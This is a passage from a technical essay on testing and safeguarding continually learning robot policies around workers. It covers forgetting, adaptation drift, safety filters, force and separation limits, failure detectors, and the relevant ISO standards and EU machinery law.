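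Stored experience is harder to test than the handover robot's stored preferences, which a tester can read and set to any value. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a VLA that takes a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards as an extra input. The record improved its success in simulation and on real robots while its parameters stayed fixed. Its policy therefore counts as frozen even though its behaviour changes, so a tester has to treat the record as part of the version.

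A robot can also retrain its own network on site. *ExpReS-VLA* (2025) deals with a robot that does this with limited memory and computing power and must keep its earlier abilities. If 50 robots learned this way, the maker would soon have 50 different networks to test.

In fleet learning, the robots send their experience to a central computer, which trains one shared policy and returns it to all of them. The maker then has a single policy to test, but a fault in it can reach every factory at once.

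### What robots gain from practice

Robots can improve by learning on the job. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), success on four real tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced RECAP in *π∗0.6* and also used it to remove one fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time.

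Improvement can be uneven. In the box-assembly task, the success rate rose after the first round of practice, but the number of boxes finished per hour fell, and it doubled only after the second round. A maker who released the first version would have shipped a slower robot. Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained network because this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

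Fleets have reached higher success rates. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea and did six other tasks. The policy averaged 95 percent success, typically after a few hours of practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots. When a run failed, the software searched for successful runs that had passed through similar scenes and trained the policy more often on those parts of the runs. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent.

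The 98.3 percent success rate comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data, which is a good check that the skill carries over to other machines. But with 118 successes and two failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5 percent. The training signal also raises a safety concern, because operators marked each run only as a success or a failure, and the policy then copied actions from the successes. The simulated benchmarks showed that robots often break a safety rule in runs that count as successful. If an operator marked a handover as a success even though the arm grazed the worker's glove, the whole fleet could learn that movement.

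### What they forget

A network that trains on new tasks can lose the ability to do old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on real robot arms. They taught π0.5 five one-armed tasks in sequence, and separately five two-armed tasks, then scored from 0 to 100 how much of each task the robot could complete.

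| Training method | Average score, one-armed tasks | Average score, two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One policy, new demonstrations only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One policy, with old demonstrations mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Training on new demonstrations alone reduced the score for the second one-armed task to 0. Mixing in old demonstrations, a method called experience replay, prevented the loss. Even a store of 2 percent of the data was enough if the training used it often. The choice of rescaling statistics, the numbers in the file that Tai studied, also had a significant effect. All the training data were human demonstrations, so a robot that learns from its own attempts might forget either more or less.

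*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports much the same from simulation. Two VLAs forgot almost nothing with replay, but without it their success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues write that real robots forget more than simulations had suggested, but the losses they measured without replay, 69 and 81 points, are not very different. The simulated robots also recovered lost skills after brief retraining, so their networks had kept some of what those skills required.

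Replay may preserve a robot's earlier skills only in familiar scenes. Ruiz and colleagues trained π0 with replay on four suites of ten simulated tasks each. In the familiar scenes, average success on earlier tasks fell by at most 2.6 points, and in three suites it rose slightly. In scenes with altered lighting, camera angle, wording or other conditions, it fell by 16 to 48 points as training went on, often to almost nothing after one or two further tasks. The experiment covers one model, trained once, so the figures may not hold for others.

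Suppose the handover robot learns to hand over a new pipe. Its maker repeats the old bracket tests in the same hall and lighting, and the robot passes. It may still have lost the ability to hand over brackets in evening light. Repeated tests therefore need to include altered scenes as well as the original ones. They also need to cover safety violations. These studies measured success or progress, which can't show whether a robot that has forgotten a task stops harmlessly or swings its arm into someone.

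### How many settings must a tester try?

If each of the handover robot's three manner settings can take five values, there are 5³ = 125 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 37,500 trials, or 625 hours at one minute per trial.

Testing each setting only at its lowest and highest values takes much less time. There are 2³ = 8 combinations, which require 2,400 trials, or 40 hours. These combinations include the fast, close approach that leaves the worker the least time to react.

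This shortcut is valid only if the risk never peaks in between. That holds if changing one setting, with the other two fixed, always moves the risk in the same direction. But people's reactions can easily break this pattern. When the arm is very slow, it can't hurt the worker much, and when it is very fast, she keeps her hands away. At a medium speed, she may think she has time to reach past it for a screwdriver. Simulating all 125 combinations could reveal such a peak, but only if the simulation includes the worker reaching for the screwdriver.

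The maker can reduce testing by limiting what may adapt. If persistence stays fixed, four extremes remain, and 1,200 trials cover them. The worker loses some convenience, but that may be better than having to test a feature she hardly notices. A change to the network would invalidate these trials too, so limiting the settings helps most when the policy is frozen.

### Which test would catch a slow drift?

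The original handover robot broke the rule that its hand must not move faster than 0.25 metres per second within a metre of a person. Suppose the maker redesigns it to swing each part to a preferred distance of 1.2 metres from the worker, where 0.5 metres per second is allowed, and then move slowly the rest of the way. The robot still adapts the preferred distance, shortening it by 0.05 millimetres after every handover in which the worker doesn't step back.

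With one worker who never steps back, and 200 handovers a day, the robot comes 1 centimetre closer each day. It reaches the 1-metre mark after 20 working days and 0.7 metres after 50. The robustness score of the fast swing falls from max(1.2 − 1.0, 0.25 − 0.5) = 0.2 to max(0.7 − 1.0, 0.25 − 0.5) = −0.25, a clear violation.

| Check | Distance at the time | Does it catch the drift? |
|---|---|---|
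| 300 trials at the delivery setting | 1.2 m | No |
| Trials at the extremes of the permitted range | 0.7 m | Yes, before delivery |
| Daily comparison with the day before, allowing 5 cm | 1 cm less each day | Never |
| Test suite after 30 working days, with the settings reset | 1.2 m | No |
| The same suite with the robot's current settings | 0.9 m | Yes, after about 10 days of violations |
| Alarm when the distance is 10 cm from its delivery value | 1.1 m | Yes, about 10 days before the first violation |

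Trials at the extremes would have been enough if the maker had tested the whole range the software permits. The daily comparison fails because no single day's change is large, so a monitor should also compare the robot with the version that passed the tests. A fixed minimum of 1.0 metre would be simpler than any of these checks.

Drift in a network is harder to monitor, because no single number corresponds to the preferred distance. The robot can log how close its hand comes to people, how fast the hand moves and how often people pull away, and raise an alarm when these figures shift. The alarm can't show whether the network, the lighting or the worker has changed, but it gives the maker a reason to repeat the tests.

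### Approving a change before it takes effect

Monitoring detects a change after the robot has begun to act on it. RoboSAPIENS, a research project with partners across Europe, aims to check each adaptation first. Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, start from an established loop for self-adapting software and add a step called "Legitimate". In the handover robot, the extended loop could work like this:

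1. Monitor: the software records that the worker has not stepped back for weeks.
2. Analyse: it infers that she would accept a shorter distance.
3. Plan: it proposes 0.95 metres.
4. Legitimate: it tries the plan in a digital twin, a simulation matched to the actual robot and its surroundings. The hand moves at 0.5 metres per second within a metre of her, so the plan fails. A new plan with a slower swing passes.
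5. Execute: the robot adopts the approved plan.

All five steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the robot, its surroundings and the people in them. The Legitimate step can also call for experiments on the physical robot. A separate trustworthiness checker between the loop and the robot enforces basic rules and checks the assumptions behind each plan. This check is useful because the simulation might have modelled the worker as standing when she is in fact kneeling by the bench.

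One of the project's planned demonstrations is a robot that takes laptops apart. When a screw won't come out, the robot should plan to use a different tool or force and simulate the new plan before trying it. The project began in January 2024 and had few results when the paper appeared. Larsen and colleagues put the word "guarantee" in quotation marks because wrong sensor data could still mislead the whole system. Like other simulations, the digital twin is also weak at modelling contact forces and people's reactions, so it would be better at rejecting a fast swing at 0.95 metres than at predicting whether the worker will flinch.

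If a bad change gets through, the maker needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version, restoring its network, statistics file, settings and stored experience together. An old network with new settings may be a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback can't restore the worker's habits, so she may go on timing her movements to suit the newer version.

### Proving and repairing a learned policy

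For small problems, software can calculate the risk of a changed policy without running trials. *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (Pathak, Metta and Tacchella, 2014) applied probabilistic model checking to learned robot policies that choose actions partly at random. The tester describes the task as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, then sets a limit such as "the probability of ever hitting a hand is at most 0.001". The software calculates whether the policy meets this limit. If it doesn't, automated repair adjusts the policy until it does.

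A toy version of the handover shows the principle. The worker's hand is in the way, and at each step the policy advances with probability a and otherwise waits. An advance hits the hand with probability 0.1. If there is no hit, the hand leaves with probability 0.2 before the next step. The probability x of an eventual hit then satisfies

x = 0.1a + (1 − 0.1a) × 0.8 × x

With a = 0.02, x is about 0.01, ten times the limit. Reducing a to 0.002 lowers x to 0.001, so the repaired policy waits more often. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and the software could repeat it after every change.

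Pathak and colleagues obtained promising results on what they call a realistic set-up, but only "under certain restrictions on state-space". The toy example has three states: hand in the way, hand gone and hand hit. If the model also recorded the positions of the robot's hand and the worker's hand, each on a 1-centimetre grid in a cube 1 metre wide, it would need a million times a million, or 10¹², states. A VLA's camera images have vastly more possible values. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to neural networks by building a simplified model of how the controller runs, but building one that covers every image a VLA might receive is a far larger problem.

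The answer is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the hand left with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the repaired policy would hit it about twice as often as calculated. Model checking therefore suits the handover robot's settings and its rules for waiting better than it suits the network that moves the arm.

### Should makers freeze the policy?

The best argument for freezing the policy is that evidence can accumulate. Fifty handover robots make 10,000 handovers a day, so a frozen version could complete the 300,000 clean handovers needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 in 30 working days. If the maker updates the policy every week, each version makes only 50,000. Even if all of those are clean, the bound is only about 1 in 17,000, and the count starts again with the next version. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots can also run different versions at the same time,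 so a total for the fleet would mix their results.

Wang and colleagues argue against freezing because robots in use meet new objects, users and rare failures that no fixed data set covers, and a frozen policy will keep making the same mistake. Suppose the factory buys dark gloves that the handover robot's cameras often miss. The network hasn't changed, but the trials with pale gloves are poor evidence of how the robot will perform with dark ones. Freezing preserves the evidence only while the robot stays in the operating domain where the maker tested it.

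However, a robot that keeps learning might not correct the fault. It would have to encounter the problem, and a person or a system would have to record the collisions as failures. The robot could hit people while it learned.

Makers can also let robots collect experience while the policy stays frozen, then retrain the policy in the laboratory and release a new version only after testing. RECAP already works in such rounds, though Amin and colleagues chose them for convenience and see continuous learning as a promising next step. Wang and colleagues object that this cycle adapts too slowly. How much that matters depends on how fast the surroundings change and how long the tests take. Five test robots could run the 2,400 trials at the extremes in eight hours, which makes weekly releases feasible if a bound of 1 percent for each combination is enough. That bound is too loose for rare collisions,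 and more frequent updates would weaken the evidence further.

Tested releases seem the better choice on present evidence for a robot within reach of people. The gains from practice are large, but the experiments measured them mainly as task success, and Ruiz and colleagues' results suggest that a familiar test suite can miss serious losses. The drawback of tested releases is that a known fault remains until the next release. In the dark-glove case, the factory would have to go back to pale gloves or take the robots out of service while the maker retrained and tested the policy.

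## What protects people when testing has missed something?

A fault that the tests missed stays in the robot until somebody notices it, as the trouble with dark gloves would. Until then, the worker needs protection that doesn't depend on the policy. An independent protective layer, a separate part of the machine with its own sensors and electronics, limits what the arm can do regardless of what the policy commands. For example, it might cap the speed of the hand or stop the arm when someone comes too close.

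### Why the layer should be simple

A speed cap is much easier to check than a network with billions of parameters, because it only compares a measured speed with a limit. A tester can try speeds just below and just above the limit, then disconnect the sensor to see whether the arm stops. Engineers call the cap a safety function because its failure would directly raise the risk of injury. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, calls for safety functions that no single fault can disable.

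Under the DGUV guide, anyone who measures the force of a collision has to switch off all limits that are not safety functions, or assume the highest speed and force the robot could reach. Suppose the handover robot's adaptive personality system never sets a speed above 0.5 metres per second, but the safety controller allows 1.0. The tester then has to assume 1.0, however slowly the robot has moved so far. DGUV also rules out any change to the safety limits that would create a hazard, so the adaptive software may adjust settings within the limits but must not be able to change the limits themselves.

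### Keeping enough distance to stop

Speed and separation monitoring is a safety function that keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before it touches them. In the version that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the robot runs at full speed while the person is in an outer zone, slows down when she enters a middle zone, and stops when she enters an inner one. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification mentioned earlier, gives a formula for the smallest permissible distance, which *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) sets out as

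S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop, and S_s is how far it travels while stopping. C is how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second, a default walking speed.

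Suppose the handover robot's hand moves at 0.5 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowances C and Z add up to 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The worker walks towards the robot | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The hand moves before braking starts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The hand moves while braking steadily | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
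| Allowances | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.065 |

The robot has to begin stopping when the worker is about 1.07 metres away. The earlier rule slows the hand only within 1.0 metre, which is about 7 centimetres too late to guarantee a stop before contact. More than half of that 1.07 metres comes from the worker's movement, so stopping a tenth of a second sooner would shorten it by about 20 centimetres.

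The policy can't do this job itself because it acts every 0.3 seconds. By the same formula, a reaction time that long would increase the distance to about 1.5 metres, or to over 7 metres if the arm had to finish a chunk of ten actions first.

Published distances differ widely because they are based on different assumptions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates 0.35 metres for a small workspace, partly by assuming that the person moves at only 0.8 metres per second. With the default of 1.6, the result would be 0.53 metres. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a robot as fast as the handover robot, but measures it from the robot's base. The definition quoted in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) measures the distance from any moving hazardous part, which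 in a handover includes the bracket in the gripper. In an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, an arm moving at 5 metres per second needs only 0.24 metres, before some allowances are added. The example assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres, but an arm braking steadily over that time would travel 25 centimetres. A tester should therefore measure the stopping distance at full speed and with the heaviest part.

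A maker can also rearrange the formula to find the highest permissible speed at each distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If the handover robot always brakes at the same rate, its hand may move at about 0.13 metres per second when the worker is 60 centimetres away, and must stop once she is within 46 centimetres. The robot could therefore never bring a part all the way to her, and she would have to reach out and take it from the stationary hand.

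### Limiting the force of a contact

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that power and force limiting permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below set limits, whereas separation monitoring permits no contact. A robot that puts parts into people's hands therefore has to rely on force limits for the final part of the movement.

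DGUV lists limits for 29 points on the body and notes that ISO/TS 15066 adopted them. The force limits include these:

| Body region | Clamping | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No value |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N |

The specification gives no impact limit for the head, so the layout of the workplace has to keep the arm away from people's heads. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* by Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the working group. Makers should therefore take their limits from the new edition.

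A rough calculation shows whether the handover robot would comply. For the hand, DGUV recommends measuring the impact with a fixed device containing a spring with a stiffness k of 75 newtons per millimetre. If a mass m hits the spring at speed v and all its energy goes into the spring, the peak force is

F = v × √(m × k)

With the arm's effective mass of 8 kilograms, this gives 232 newtons at the factory speed of 0.3 metres per second, which is below the impact limit of 280 newtons for a worker's hand. At 0.5 metres per second, the speed the robot adopted with the quick worker, the force is 387 newtons, well above the limit. The safety controller would have to cap the robot's hand at 0.36 metres per second near people to stay within it. The formula leaves out the push of the motors and any movement of the worker's hand towards the robot, so the maker would still need to take measurements.

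Pressure has its own limits, separate from those for force, and a contact that exceeds either fails. On the back of the hand, the pressure limit is about 200 newtons per square centimetre for clamping and twice that for an impact. If 232 newtons reach the skin through half a square centimetre of bracket edge, the pressure is 464 newtons per square centimetre, which is too high even at the factory speed. DGUV suggests reducing force and speed first, then adding padding, larger surfaces or an elastic gripper. It considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of work.

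A robot that stays within the pressure and force limits can still cause slight pain. The pressure limits come from a study of the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain. DGUV set the limits at the third quartile, which presumably means three quarters of the participants already felt pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues) describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary.

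Built-in force limiting in the arm is not enough, because the gripper and the part it is holding also touch the worker. A technical report listed by StandICT.eu warns that such a robot is not safe "out of the box". A stopped arm can also keep squeezing a trapped hand, so DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

A maker can combine the two methods, which *Safe physical HRI* discusses together. The arm moves fast while nobody is near, but before anyone can reach it, it slows to a speed at which contact is permissible. Slowing from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second takes half as long as stopping, so by the same reasoning the arm has to start slowing when the worker is about 0.8 metres away. The 1.0 metre rule would be early enough, provided contact at 0.25 metres per second stays within the limits for whatever the robot is carrying.

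### Filters that correct the policy

A protective stop keeps the worker safe but leaves the handover unfinished. A runtime safety filter checks each action of the policy while the robot runs, and changes or blocks unsafe ones so that the robot can carry on. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from danger and is negative when the robot is in an unsafe state. The filter permits an action only if

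(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Suppose h is the distance between the hand and an obstacle minus 10 centimetres, and α(h) is 2h. When h is 50 centimetres, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second. When h is 10 centimetres, it may approach at 0.2, and when h is zero, it may not approach at all. If the policy commands something faster, the filter picks the permitted action closest to it, so the hand can still move sideways.

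If the robot starts in a safe state, this condition keeps it in one, but only if the measured distances are right, the arm moves as commanded and the filter runs often enough. With α(h) = 4h and one check per 0.3-second control step, a hand 10 centimetres from the boundary could move towards it at 0.4 metres per second for the whole step. It would travel 12 centimetres and cross the boundary before the next check.

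Filters can also disrupt the policy. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs per task and setting. Each VLA learned from 200 demonstrations per task, but the kind of demonstration varied.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that finished the task without a collision |
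|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path only | On | 100% | 5 to 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 100% | 65 to 75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | On | 100% | 75 to 90% |

When the filter steered the arm round the obstacle, a policy trained on the ordinary demonstrations often failed to continue, because the arm had reached positions that those demonstrations had not covered. The same weakness lets small copying errors grow. Varied demonstrations helped because they covered more of these positions, even when they contained no obstacle.

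The policies still needed the filter after varied training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the π0.5 policies with varied training collided in 20 to 35 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and in 50 to 65 percent with unfamiliar ones. A maker therefore has to test the policy and the filter together, because adding a filter after the tests would change the behaviour they measured.

The table covers 240 filtered runs without a collision, which would put the upper bound on the collision rate at about 1.2 percent if the runs were independent. But the obstacles were objects on a table rather than moving people. The filter also represented only the gripper end of the arm, so it could not have prevented the elbow from hitting someone, and it depended on an image-recognition model to find the obstacle. In a handover, the worker's hand is both the obstacle and the goal, so the maker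 would have to define h to allow a slow approach to her palm but not to her face.

### Filters that take rules in words

Somebody has to write a barrier function for each kind of danger. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, instead trained one filter that takes rules in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". For each action the policy proposes, a network called a critic estimates how close the robot would come to breaking the rule if it took that action and then did everything possible to stay safe. The critic has to look ahead because an arm that hasn't touched anything may already be moving too fast to stop in time. If the robot would come too close, the filter samples other actions and picks the one most similar to the original that the critic rates as safe enough.

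The results, from 50 simulated scenes per task, are modest. With camera images as input, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 46 percent when the robot had to place a block, and from 84 to 72 percent when it had to wipe a surface. The filter also made the robot much worse at both tasks. Its success rate at placing the block fell from 100 to 40 percent, and the share of dirt it wiped away fell from 62 to 6 percent. The collision rate for the block was still 46 percent when the filter had the exact positions of all objects, so poor vision can't be the only problem.

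The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. When a controller steered the arm towards an object in the block task, the arm touched it in 26 percent of runs if the rule named it and in 74 percent if the rule didn't. With objects not in the training data, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so naming the object made little difference. Tabbara and colleagues say the filter can't guarantee that the robot will follow a rule.

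They also tested whether eleven models that read images and text could tell from a picture if the robot had broken a rule. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4 percent of 250 violations and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of 250 harmless scenes. Several others classified nearly every scene as harmless. A filter with rules written in words might one day cover dangers that are hard to put into a formula, but with these error rates the handover robot could use one only in addition to its speed and force limits.

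### Noticing that a run is going wrong

A failure detector monitors the robot throughout a run and raises an alarm when it seems to be failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a detector first published in 2024 that combines two methods.

The first looks for erratic behaviour. The policy predicts actions in overlapping chunks, so it predicts the same moment more than once. If one prediction takes the arm to the left of a box and the next takes it to the right, something is probably wrong. Since the policy's movements are partly random, Sentinel samples many possible chunks each time and measures how much the new set differs from the previous one. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold so that about 95 percent of successful runs stayed below it.

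The second method catches robots that fail calmly, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. A vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, with a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Agia tested both methods on a real robot that had to push a chair into place:

| Method | Failed runs detected | False alarms in successful runs |
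|---|---|---|
| Consistency of actions | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Video model (GPT-4o) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In simulation, each method's detection rate depended on the kind of failure. In a test made up mainly of calm failures, the consistency check alone detected only 44 percent, and adding the video model raised the rate to 93 percent. In a test of erratic failures, the video model alone detected 77 percent. The two together detected all of them, but also raised false alarms in 13 percent of the successful runs.

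Detecting ten failures out of ten is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26 percent. False alarms may be the bigger obstacle in a factory. With a false alarm rate of one in ten, the handover robot would stop needlessly about 20 times a day, and even the intended rate of one in twenty would cause ten needless stops a day.

Sentinel is also too slow to protect a hand. With the chair, the alarm came after 9.6 seconds on average, and GPT-4o took about 14 seconds to answer a query. Newer models may well be faster, but the worker has only 0.8 seconds at the robot's closest and fastest settings. Agia writes that the method detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them. It can therefore raise an alarm before a run ends, but usually after the robot has begun to go wrong. For the handover robot, it would be more useful for stopping endless attempts to grip a bracket,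 or for marking runs for an engineer to check.

### Missed people, blades and hot liquids

Separation monitoring protects only people whom the sensors detect. A scanner near the floor might detect a worker's legs but miss her arm as she reaches across a bench. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* lists accuracy, reliability and error rates among the properties that engineers must evaluate in any safety component.

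This becomes harder when the sensor system itself uses machine learning. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that locates people with neural networks so that the robot can speed up whenever everyone is far enough away. That saves time compared with a fixed low speed, but it makes the protection depend on a learned component. The dark gloves could then cause the policy and the system protecting people from its errors to fail at the same time.

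Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement in 1 of 10,000 handovers, and the protective layer's sensors fail to detect the worker in 1 of 1,000. If the two faults are unrelated, they coincide once in 10 million handovers, or about once in 1,000 working days for a fleet of 50 robots that makes 10,000 handovers a day in total. If dark gloves cause both faults, almost every dangerous movement could go unstopped, about one a day. The protective layer should therefore use a different kind of sensor from the policy, such as a laser scanner if the policy uses cameras.

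Force limits leave a different gap, because a weak robot can still injure someone with what it is holding. Hot coffee, for example, can scald without any force. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asks whether a weak, force-limited robot would be acceptable if it were handling a knife. Under the pressure limits, it probably would not be. A blade with an edge 0.02 millimetres wide that touches the skin along 2 centimetres has a contact area of 0.004 square centimetres. A push of only 10 newtons then produces 2,500 newtons per square centimetre, more than twelve times the clamping limit for the back of the hand.

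Such hazards need their own protection. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes a robot that confines its movements to a region above the cutting board and also detects unexpected contact. The handover robot can't keep its parts away from people, so its maker would have to exclude bare blades and open containers of hot liquid from the operating domain, or require a sheath or lid. Checking that the sheath is in place would then also be a safety function.

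### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When an industrial arm loses power, its brakes can hold it in place, but a humanoid may fall on someone. No standard yet specifies how to stop one safely. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that in July 2025 an ISO working group began writing a standard for industrial robots that balance, with a three-year timeline. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the group, says the group wants to define the safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Novanta does not propose a stopping method.

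One possible method is a controlled stop, in which the robot freezes its arms, keeps balancing and cuts the power only after it has knelt or sat down. If the system took 0.1 seconds to react and the robot took 2 seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover almost 3.4 metres before it was down. With the same 0.3 metres of allowances as before, the stop would have to begin when the person was about 3.7 metres away, compared with 1.07 metres for the handover robot. A frame or tether could catch a falling robot in a fixed workplace, but would restrict where it could walk. If the job doesn't require legs, a maker could also put the arms on a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

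A controlled stop also depends on the balance controller, which would have to keep working during the fault that triggered the stop. If that controller is a learned network, the protective layer is no longer simple or independent of what the robot has learned. The maker would have to show that the robot can kneel safely after a push, on an oily floor or with a heavy part in its hands. Until then, a barrier placed beyond the reach of a falling robot is more dependable.

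## What do standards and laws require before deployment?

The force limits and stopping distances described so far come from standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Laws set duties, usually in broad terms, and a maker who follows a suitable standard can more easily show that a robot meets them.

### What ISO 10218 covers

Part 1 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the application, which includes the robot, its gripper, the parts it handles, the workstation and the task. For the handover robot, Part 1 would cover the arm's brakes and stop functions, and Part 2 would cover the sharp bracket and the fixture where a hand could get trapped. An arm that is acceptable when it hands over foam blocks may be unacceptable when it hands over brackets, so the new edition refers to collaborative applications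 instead of collaborative robots. It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, so the limits on force and distance are now part of the same assessment.

The standard also covers functional safety, meaning that safety functions must work reliably even when components fail. Engineers grade this reliability in performance levels, and a typical level for robots, called d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take 3 million hours, or 180 million handovers, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors and from how the circuits back each other up. They can't do this for a learned policy, because its dangerous actions don't come from worn-out parts.

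Neither part of ISO 10218 sets a pass mark for a learned policy. The policy may command almost anything as long as the safety functions keep the arm within its limits. This approach works well for speed and force, but less well when a robot brings a hot casting instead of a bracket. Whoever assembles the application must still consider such hazards in the risk assessment, with little guidance on estimating their probability.

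Some other documents deal with machine learning directly. IBF Solutions, a supplier of services for machine makers, lists a 2021 technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5, on what machine learning means for machine safety. The draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment, incorporates the report's contents and addresses unintended behaviour that an AI develops on its own. Another report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), covers functional safety and AI. Technical reports provide information rather than requirements, so a maker can't certify a robot against either one.

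ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots on which Novanta reported, was a committee draft in June 2026, although some trade articles describe it as published. National committees comment on the text at that stage, and its requirements can still change. ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, such as those that fetch things for people at home, and the revision extends it to service robots in general. The handover robot would fall under ISO 13482 only if its maker adapted it for a place such as a hospital.

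### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will be the main EU law for robots from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, which still governs robots placed on the market before that date. Under the new law, a maker must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III, compile technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity before it may put the CE marking on the robot and sell it.

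For most machines the maker carries out this assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an official summary, lists six categories that need an outside assessment. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts and guards for drive shafts. The other two concern machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, if a company sells them separately
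- machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold that system separately

The outside assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised for this work. In the usual procedure, it examines the documentation and a specimen of the product, has tests carried out, and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. If a machine has a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only that system. If a learned component has already been assessed for its supplier, the robot's maker doesn't need a second assessment just for installing it.

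### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The law doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in its main list of definitions or in Annex III. A person detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly has such behaviour, but it is unclear whether the term also covers a detector that no longer learns.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that most components based on machine learning will have to meet the stricter requirements, including those trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. It reasons that these components evolved during training and show the results in operation, and that regulators are worried about unpredictability, which remains after the learning has stopped. A certifier would gain business from this reading, though it may still be correct.

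The best evidence on both sides is in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't create duties themselves. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" from outside assessment, and a locked network can't learn. Annex III also mentions a "learning phase" and hazards that arise during a machine's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour. These phrases fit a machine that changes after delivery.

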